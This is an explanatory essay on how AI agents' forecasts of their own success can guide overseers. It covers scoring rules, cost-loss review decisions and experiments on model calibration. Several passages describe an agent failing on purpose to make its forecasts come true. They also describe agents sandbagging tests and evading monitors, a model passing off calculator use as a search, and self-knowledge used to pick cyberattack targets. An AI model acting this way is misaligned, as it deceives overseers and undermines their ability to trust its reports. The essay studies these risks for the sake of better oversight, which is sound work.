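The slope wouldn't necessarily reveal whether an agent had made its forecasts come true. If an agent picked a forecast at random for each task and then worked for exactly that long, its slope and typical factor would both be a perfect 1. An overseer would need to compare the forecasts with runs where the agent had no target time, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did in their main experiment. Transcripts can also help, although an agent that rechecks finished work may be either filling time or improving the result.

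The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of outcome being forecast. An agent can nearly always deliberately take longer or fail, but it can't always finish faster or succeed. An agent that wants its forecasts to look accurate therefore has a reason to forecast long runtimes and low chances of success. It can usually choose whether to refuse a request, so it could make almost any forecast about refusals come true.

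In the earlier test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave their forecasts at the start of the same response in which they did the work. Opus gave similar forecasts for most tasks but took between 10 and 177 minutes, so it can't have been following them closely. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko later moved the forecast to a separate session, because making it in the same response could change how long an agent worked. They didn't measure that effect on its own.

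### Whether stating a forecast changes later conduct

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of stating a probability forecast on a model's later conduct. The closest evidence comes from Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They asked 11 models to rate their attitudes and intentions, for example about turning over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then measured their behaviour. They ran both steps with each model in a single conversation and also in separate ones, without instructing it to be consistent.

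When ratings and behaviour came from the same conversation, their average correlation was 0.40 across three tasks, which tested risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure. When they came from separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for social pressure. It held up better for honesty and for a fourth task on implicit bias, where behaviour depended less on the conversation.

This suggests that asking a model about its behaviour can change what it does next. But the question may cause this change, rather than the model's answer. Each questionnaire described an approach, such as avoiding losses, and Kocielnik and colleagues found that models tended to adopt an approach after evaluating it. The ratings also weren't probabilities, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a forecast of 80 per cent would affect success.

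A direct test would assign forecasts at random. Researchers could insert a forecast of 30 or 70 per cent into the conversation as if the model had made it, and measure how often the model succeeds. If it succeeded in 32 per cent of 200 attempts after the 30 per cent forecast and 48 per cent of 200 after the 70 per cent forecast, the estimated slope of f would be 0.16 / 0.4 = 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.12. A third group with no forecast would show whether asking for a forecast changes the success rate.

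### Separate sessions and hidden forecasts

The simplest remedy is to run the task in a separate session, where the copy of the model that performs it can't see the forecast. Most experiments on self-forecasts already do this, so their results are unlikely to come from models acting out their forecasts.

Even when a model makes a forecast in one session and does the task in another, training can teach it to make the forecast come true, because both sessions use the same weights. If the reward for accurate forecasts applies to both sessions, the model could learn to forecast failure in one and fail in the other, without any message passing between them. Developers can reduce this risk by applying the reward only to the forecasting session.

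Hiding the forecast from the acting copy doesn't stop the overseer from reacting to it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. No forecast can be correct for these patients, because a forecast above 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent and any other forecast leaves it at 90. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, so these patients don't get the extra care they need. The same could happen if an overseer helped an agent only when the agent forecast a high chance of failure.

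One response is to ask what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Heitzig objects that this describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read the answer and may act on it. The answer could still be a useful estimate of what happens without intervention, but researchers can check it only in cases where nobody intervened.

### Conditional forecasts

An overseer can instead ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision, such as "40 per cent if I work alone, and 80 per cent if an expert helps". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast affects the outcome only through the overseer's decision, because the chance of success given each decision then doesn't depend on the forecast. If the forecast can also affect the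 outcome in another way, a correct one may not exist. A self-forecast can also affect the outcome by changing the model's effort, so the acting copy still shouldn't see it.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one may get a better Brier score. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success with one tool and a 25 per cent chance with another, and the overseer picks the tool with the higher forecast. If the agent forecasts honestly, the overseer picks the better tool, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the agent forecasts only 20 per cent for the better tool, the overseer picks the worse one, and the expected score improves to 0.1875 because the worse tool's outcome is easier to predict. Nobody then uses the better tool, so the false forecast is never tested.

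Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, leaving out how predictable the outcome was. If an agent makes n attempts under the same decision, and a share o of them succeed after a forecast of p, an unbiased estimate of the squared gap is:

(p − o)² − o(1 − o)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in the success rate. In the example where announcing p gives a success rate of 0.2 + 0.4p, the expected value of this estimate is (0.6p − 0.2)². This is 0 at the fixed point, p = 1/3, and 0.04 at p = 0, so the agent no longer gains by announcing zero.

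The method needs at least two outcomes for each decision, which takes a lot of resources when tasks are long. It also doesn't penalise an agent that announces failure and then always fails, because that forecast has no gap either. The method removes the advantage of failing deliberately over forecasting honestly, but the overseer still has to give the agent another reason to try.

### Competing forecasters

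Hudson proposes a different solution, in which two or more forecasters compete. With two, each forecaster's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Neither then gains by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises both accuracies equally.

If both forecasters in the example with two tools give the better tool only a 20 per cent chance, either could gain by switching to the honest forecast of 50 per cent. An overseer that goes by the more favourable forecast for each tool would then pick the better one. The honest forecaster's expected Brier score would be 0.25, beating its rival's 0.34 by 0.09. Hudson proves that competition of this kind makes honest forecasts an equilibrium, in which no forecaster gains by changing its report alone. Hudson also proves that the overseer picks the best option in every equilibrium.

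Hudson also tested the idea with small models in an artificial environment that had eight actions and eight outcomes. Competition made forecasts more accurate across all actions and led to better decisions than ordinary training. It also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information, and nobody knows whether the results would carry over to realistic tasks.

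Competition could make matters worse if one of the forecasters also performs the task. Suppose the acting model and an outside forecaster both expect a 60 per cent chance of success. If both forecast 60 per cent, their scores are equal. But if the acting model forecasts zero and fails on purpose, its Brier score is 0 and its rival's is 0.36, which puts it ahead by 0.36. Without a competitor, doing the same would improve its expected score by only 0.24. The competing forecasters should therefore be separate from the acting model, and the acting model's rewards shouldn't depend on their scores.

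## When a self-forecast helps an overseer decide

An overseer who receives a self-forecast has to decide whether to act on it, for example by reviewing the agent's work or giving the task to someone else. Even an accurate forecast has value, in Murphy's sense, only if it helps someone decide. Doswell and Brooks, in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (1998), give the example of a farmer who has less than an hour's warning of hail and can do very little to save the crop. Similarly, a forecast that an agent will probably delete the wrong files is useless if nobody can stop the agent or restore the files.

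### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists often measure value with the cost-loss model, which Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces back to the early twentieth century. Suppose that reviewing a task costs C, that an unreviewed failure causes a loss of L, and that a review always prevents the loss. If the chance of failure is q, reviewing costs C and not reviewing costs qL on average. Reviewing is therefore cheaper when:

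q > C / L

The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio. If a review costs 5 and a failure costs 10, the overseer should review any task with more than a 50 per cent chance of failure. If a review costs 3, the threshold falls to 30 per cent.

An overseer who has no forecasts but knows the failure rate can choose the cheaper of two policies, reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. Relative value compares the forecasts with that choice:

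Relative value = (cost without forecasts − cost with forecasts) / (cost without forecasts − cost with perfect forecasts)

Perfect forecasts have a relative value of 1, and forecasts that save nothing have a value of 0. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) advise using the base rate instead of the forecasts if the value is negative.

The invented agent with 100 forecasts failed 55 times. It failed on 20 of the 50 tasks where it forecast a 0.9 chance of success, 18 of the 30 where it forecast 0.6, and 17 of the 20 where it forecast 0.3. With a loss of 10 for each unreviewed failure, the total costs are:

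| Policy | Total cost, review costs 5 | Relative value | Total cost, review costs 3 | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always review | 500 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Never review | 550 | −0.22 | 550 | −1.85 |
| Use raw forecasts | 480 | 0.09 | 350 | −0.37 |
| Use recalibrated forecasts | 450 | 0.22 | 300 | 0 |
| Use perfect forecasts | 275 | 1 | 165 | 1 |

When a review costs 5, an overseer who believes the raw forecasts will review only the 20 tasks rated 0.3. The reviews cost 100 and the 38 failures among the other tasks cost 380, for a total of 480. Recalibration raises the estimated chance of failure on the tasks rated 0.6 from 40 to 60 per cent, so the overseer reviews those too. The 50 reviews then cost 250 and the remaining 20 failures cost 200, for a total of 450.

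When a review costs 3, the raw forecasts do harm. The overseer skips the 50 tasks rated 0.9 because their stated chance of failure is only 10 per cent. This saves 150 in reviews but lets through 20 failures, which cost 200. After recalibration, the overseer knows that even these tasks fail 40 per cent of the time, and so reviews everything. This removes the harm, but the forecasts no longer save anything.

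### Why skill doesn't settle the question

The agent's forecasts have a negative Brier skill, −0.13, yet they help an overseer whose reviews cost 5. The two results are compatible because the Brier skill score covers every possible cost-loss ratio. Let p be the stated chance of failure, and let x be 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. With a loss of 1, the overseer's cost for the task, averaged over all ratios from 0 to 1, is:

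p²/2 + x(1 − p) = (p − x)²/2 + x/2

The term p²/2 is the average cost of reviewing, which happens whenever the ratio is below p, and x(1 − p) is the average loss from failures the overseer doesn't review. Over many tasks, the average cost is therefore half the Brier score plus half the failure rate. With perfect forecasts, the average cost is half the failure rate, and always forecasting the base rate adds half the uncertainty term. The total saving over base-rate forecasts, as a share of what perfect forecasts would save, is 1 minus the Brier score divided by the uncertainty term, which is the Brier skill score. Richardson credits this result to a 1966 paper by Murphy.

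So a skill of −0.13 means that the agent's forecasts would do more harm than good across a group of overseers spread evenly over all cost-loss ratios. If overseers take the forecasts at face value, they are worse off at ratios between 0.10 and about 0.47, better off between about 0.48 and 0.70, and unaffected elsewhere. If the forecasts are recalibrated, overseers are better off at ratios between 0.40 and 0.85 and no worse off at any ratio, at least on the tasks used for the recalibration.

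Real cost-loss ratios are unevenly distributed. Richardson lists several low estimates: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Overseers of AI agents probably also have low ratios when a failure could be serious, because an hour of review is a small loss compared with a leaked database. An overseer with a ratio of 0.05 can safely skip a review only if the forecasts identify tasks that fail less than 5 per cent of the time. The invented agent's best group fails 40 per cent of the time, so no correction to its forecasts would let this overseer safely skip a review.

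Value can also change suddenly as forecasts improve. Suppose the invented agent lowered each forecast of success by 10 points. Its Brier score would improve from 0.279 to 0.241, and its skill would become slightly positive. But an overseer whose reviews cost 3 would still skip the same 50 tasks, and the total cost would stay at 350. If the agent lowered its highest forecast to just under 0.7, that overseer would review everything, and the cost would drop to 300. As Doswell and Brooks note, value can even fall while a measure such as the hit rate improves, if the extra warnings cause expensive false alarms.

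Forecasts of rare misconduct can have a high value for some overseers and none for others. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on ten of 10,000 tasks and warns before 20 tasks, including eight of those ten. If a violation costs 1,000 times as much as a review, always reviewing and never reviewing each cost as much as 10,000 reviews. Reviewing only after a warning costs as much as 2,020 reviews, 20 for the reviews themselves and 2,000 for the two missed violations, which gives a relative value of 0.80. Richardson shows that value is highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, as it does here, and that the maximum equals the hit rate minus the false alarm rate.

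The same warnings would be useless if a violation cost only twice as much as a review, because the agent's highest forecast, 40 per cent, would be below the threshold of 50 per cent. They would also be useless if a violation cost 10,000 times as much. The threshold would then be 0.01 per cent, and the overseer would have to review everything, because the agent gave even the other tasks a 0.02 per cent chance of a violation.

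### When review is imperfect or limited

Reviewers sometimes miss errors or introduce new ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this by supposing that a reviewed item still has a probability r of being wrong. Reviewing then costs C + rL on average, so it pays only when:

q > C / L + r

With a review cost of 5, a loss of 10 and an r of 0.15, the threshold rises from 50 to 65 per cent. Reviewing all 100 of the invented agent's tasks would cost 650, and reviewing none would cost 550. With recalibrated forecasts, the overseer would review only the 20 tasks rated 0.3, at a total cost of 510. If C/L + r is 1 or more, reviewing never lowers the expected total cost.

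An overseer may also have time to review only a fixed share of tasks, in which case the order of the forecasts matters more than their exact values. *Knowing What You Know* (2026) compared two ways of choosing which 20 per cent of a model's predictions to send to a person. Choosing by the model's own confidence missed 36.3 per cent of the predictions that needed correcting, while choosing by an estimate learned from past records missed 29.1 per cent. Random choice would have missed about 80 per cent, so the model's confidence was useful, though less so than the learned estimate.

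The tasks most likely to fail aren't always the ones most worth reviewing. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. The source contained an obvious correction for some errors, such as a wrong number, but not for others, such as an overstated conclusion. They ranked the answers first by the estimated risk of an error alone, then by a score that also took into account how easy the error would be to correct and how much harm it could do. Under each ranking, they selected the top 20 per cent for review.

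Both rankings selected almost as many wrong answers as the limit allowed, but the risk ranking selected about 43 errors with a clear correction, compared with about 102 for the other. No human reviewed the answers, and the researchers themselves defined which errors were correctable, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to real reviews. An overseer with limited time should still consider how much a review would improve the outcome, as well as how likely the agent is to fail.

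### Letting the agent decide when to ask for help

Some systems let the agent decide whether to act on its own or escalate a case to a person. Its choice depends on both its confidence and its threshold, which is how confident it must be to act. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured both for eight models. Each model was told how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases. It then predicted a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking, and chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

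The researchers estimated how accurate the rule had to be before each model would act half the time. This threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 81 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano. For two other models, the estimate was above 100 per cent, which suggests they would usually escalate even if the rule were always right. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold.

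The researchers then removed the statement about accuracy and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were overconfident in 66 per cent of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80 per cent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 per cent, but it ranged from 38 points too low on some loan decisions to 27 points too high on some toxic comments.

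Telling a model the penalties for acting wrongly and for escalating helped most when it could also reason before deciding. If the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for escalating, the model should act only when it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B made the correct choice 62 per cent of the time by default, 64 per cent when told the penalties, 62 per cent when allowed to reason, and 79 per cent with both. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 per cent with both.

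Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to work through the calculation made its choices almost perfect, as long as the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt left it out, the model made up a figure and was right about 84 per cent of the time. The training had taught it to apply the cost-loss rule, but not to estimate its own chance of being right. An overseer can avoid depending on a model's hidden threshold by asking for a probability and applying the cost-loss ratio separately.

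### Forecasts and decisions about coding work

In December 2025, Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested whether models make good decisions using their own forecasts. The first of their three experiments used the 1,140 short Python tasks. They told each model that failing after predicting success would be a "very costly mistake", but every model was still overconfident. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

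In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts. Each contract was for one of the Python functions and paid one dollar for correct code but cost one dollar for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and saw the result. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation so the model could learn from them.

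The contracts came from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The 512 series covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine contracts, so half of all contracts were solvable. The expected profit per contract, in dollars, was therefore:

Profit = 0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

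A model that accepts every contract, declines every contract, or declines half at random earns nothing on average. A model with perfect forecasts earns 50 cents per contract. Declining contracts raises profit only if the model declines more of the unsolvable contracts than of the solvable ones.

GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profit rose. The profits of the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also rose considerably. AUROC improved only slightly for these models, so they hadn't become much better at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. They earned more mostly because they stopped accepting contracts they had some doubt about. Even so, Barkan and colleagues found that every model continued to forecast success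 more than half the time on average, despite failing half the tasks.

The instructions told the models that failing an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful afterwards. The rise in profits therefore doesn't show that the models would have learned this without being told. GPT-4.1 didn't act on the advice.

The experiment also can't separate self-knowledge from general knowledge about task difficulty. All the original models could solve the solvable tasks, so a model could have earned the full profit by judging which tasks are hard for language models in general.

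### Rational choices from poor forecasts

Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their stated chances of success. A model that only wants to maximise its expected profit should accept any contract with a chance above 50 per cent. A risk-averse model would require more. For each level of past profit, w, the researchers found the threshold, t, that best separated the contracts a model accepted from those it declined. At that threshold, a rational model is indifferent between accepting and declining, so:

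t × u(w + 1) + (1 − t) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Here u is the utility the model appears to attach to each level of profit. The researchers set u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1, then solved the equation for the other values. For example, if a model with no profit so far requires a 70 per cent chance of winning, then 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) is −2.33. Such a model acts as if losing a dollar were more than twice as bad as gaining one is good.

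The thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions, and every model's utility increased with profit. The models were therefore roughly rational given the chances they stated, and lost money mainly because they overstated those chances. All of them were risk-averse, which partly protected them. A model that overstates its chances by 30 points and requires a stated chance of 80 per cent makes the same decisions as an accurate model that requires 50 per cent. Risk aversion also explains why a small drop in stated confidence could make a model decline many more contracts.

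The match between forecasts and decisions is weaker evidence than it looks for Barkan and colleagues' view that models report their confidence reliably. The model gave its forecast and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to fit the forecast. The researchers also fitted the thresholds to the same decisions that the thresholds were meant to predict. A model that accepted nearly every contract would therefore match a very low threshold almost perfectly, whatever chances it stated.

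An earlier companion post, *Do LLMs know what they’re capable of?* (2025), measured how much recalibration could help. The researchers, rather than the models, decided which contracts to accept, taking any whose stated probability of success was above a threshold. With half the tasks solvable and a threshold of 50 per cent, the models' forecasts earned no more than chance. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that every contract passed this threshold. With the best threshold for its actual record, its forecasts earned about 10 cents per contract, a relative value of 0.2. The researchers chose that threshold using the same results, so an overseer should expect slightly less on new tasks.

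Recalibration helped only when the tasks were neither too easy nor too hard. If a model solves 95 per cent of tasks, accepting everything is close to the best policy, and a forecast has to be very informative to justify declining a contract. Similarly, declining everything is close to the best policy when the model nearly always fails, and a forecast has to be very informative to justify accepting a contract.

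### When to ask during a long task

The third experiment used 499 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Ten models, four of them using hidden reasoning, estimated their chance of success after every step and again after submitting their work. Most models' estimates didn't improve as the models became familiar with each task, though the researchers had expected them to.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first step for just four of the ten models, all from OpenAI. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on because their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they would solve. Their confidence grew more slowly on the tasks they would fail, and this later brought their AUROC below its starting level. Models that used hidden reasoning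 did no better than the others.

For the Sonnet models, an estimate from early in the task would have been better than the latest one for deciding which repairs to stop or check. The best time to ask depends on the model, so an overseer shouldn't assume that the latest estimate is the most useful. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may differ.

### Better forecasts for the wrong purpose

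Accurate self-forecasts can also help an agent do harm. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders. Suppose an agent could break into 10 of 100 systems but has only one attempt before someone notices. If it chooses at random, it has a 10 per cent chance of success. If it chooses from 20 systems where it forecasts success, and it can break into eight of them, its chance rises to 40 per cent, although it is no better at breaking in.

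The same applies to an agent that tries to evade oversight, or that deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To reach a particular low score, it has to know which questions it would otherwise get right. An overconfident agent will fail some questions it expected to answer correctly, so its score will be lower than it intended and may look suspicious. Barkan and colleagues conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits some of these risks, but warn that models' self-knowledge could improve quickly. They suggest directly testing forecasts on dangerous tasks, such as writing code that a monitor would fail to flag.

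Training a model to forecast itself better therefore has a drawback that the overseer's savings don't reflect. The overseer can avoid much of this problem by recalibrating the model's forecasts instead, because the correction then stays outside the model. But a model could make a similar correction itself if it has seen its own record, or if its training data described how overconfident models are.

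### Predictions as evidence for regulators

Regulators could use forecasts of a model's behaviour to judge how well its developer understands it. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, calls such tests "prediction evaluations". Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, imagines a system in which developers need a licence to release high-risk models. The test would work as follows:

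1. The developer submits a model with the results of its own safety tests.
2. The regulator designs new tests of the same general kind, but with more varied inputs.
3. The regulator describes the new tests to the developer, who can't run them.
4. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed at each one.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results.

If the predictions were poor, the regulator could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release. The developer makes these predictions, but it could base them partly on the model's self-forecasts, and the regulator could ask the model the same questions.

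Chan suggests that accuracy close to 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions would indicate poor understanding. This standard is fair only if the model succeeds on about half the tests, because otherwise someone could score higher by always giving the same answer. Chan's other suggestion avoids this problem by having the regulator compare the developer with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and how much computing power its training used.

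Chan also considers penalising developers more heavily for underestimating a dangerous capability than for overestimating it, but notes that this would encourage them to exaggerate. The regulator can instead ask for honest probabilities and act even when the probability of danger is low. If releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying it for more tests, the regulator should require the tests whenever the chance of danger exceeds 5 per cent.

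Chan is unsure whether prediction evaluations are worth the effort. Running a wider range of ordinary tests might provide more reassurance, and if nobody can predict test results well, prediction scores won't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues replayed earlier conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways. They fixed the predictions before looking at the rates after release, although they had updated the method in the meantime. Their first hypothesis was that the method would beat a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The method did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not overall. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses,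 and the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues emphasise that their method won in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the method, because it includes only categories where a forecast of no change must be badly wrong. A regulator can't know in advance which rates will change. It would be fairer to take the categories where the method predicted a large change and check how often it was right.

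OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that outside evaluators usually can't see real conversations, because they are private. When its researchers used a public collection of conversations instead, the average prediction error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside evaluator could therefore check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour, but less precisely than the developer could.

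### What to ask for with a self-forecast

An overseer can't calculate the value of a self-forecast from the forecast alone. Four other pieces of information are needed:

- **The baseline.** The overseer needs the agent's failure rate on similar tasks to work out the cost of always or never reviewing. For forecasts of conduct, it also helps to see the model's answer about AI agents in general, which may be just as accurate.
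- **The sample size.** In the invented example, using the raw forecasts saved 20 compared with always reviewing, but the standard error of that saving is about 44. It would take about 1,900 tasks, not 100, for a saving at this rate to be twice its standard error. The number of past cases matters most for forecasts close to the overseer's threshold, where a small error changes the decision.
- **The definition of the event.** It should match the loss that the overseer wants to avoid. If code that passes its tests can still damage a customer's data, a forecast of passing the tests is a forecast of the wrong event.
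- **The model version.** The record should come from the same version, with the same tools, instructions and reasoning settings. After any of these changes, the overseer should go back to the policy that is cheapest without forecasts until there are enough new results to recalibrate.
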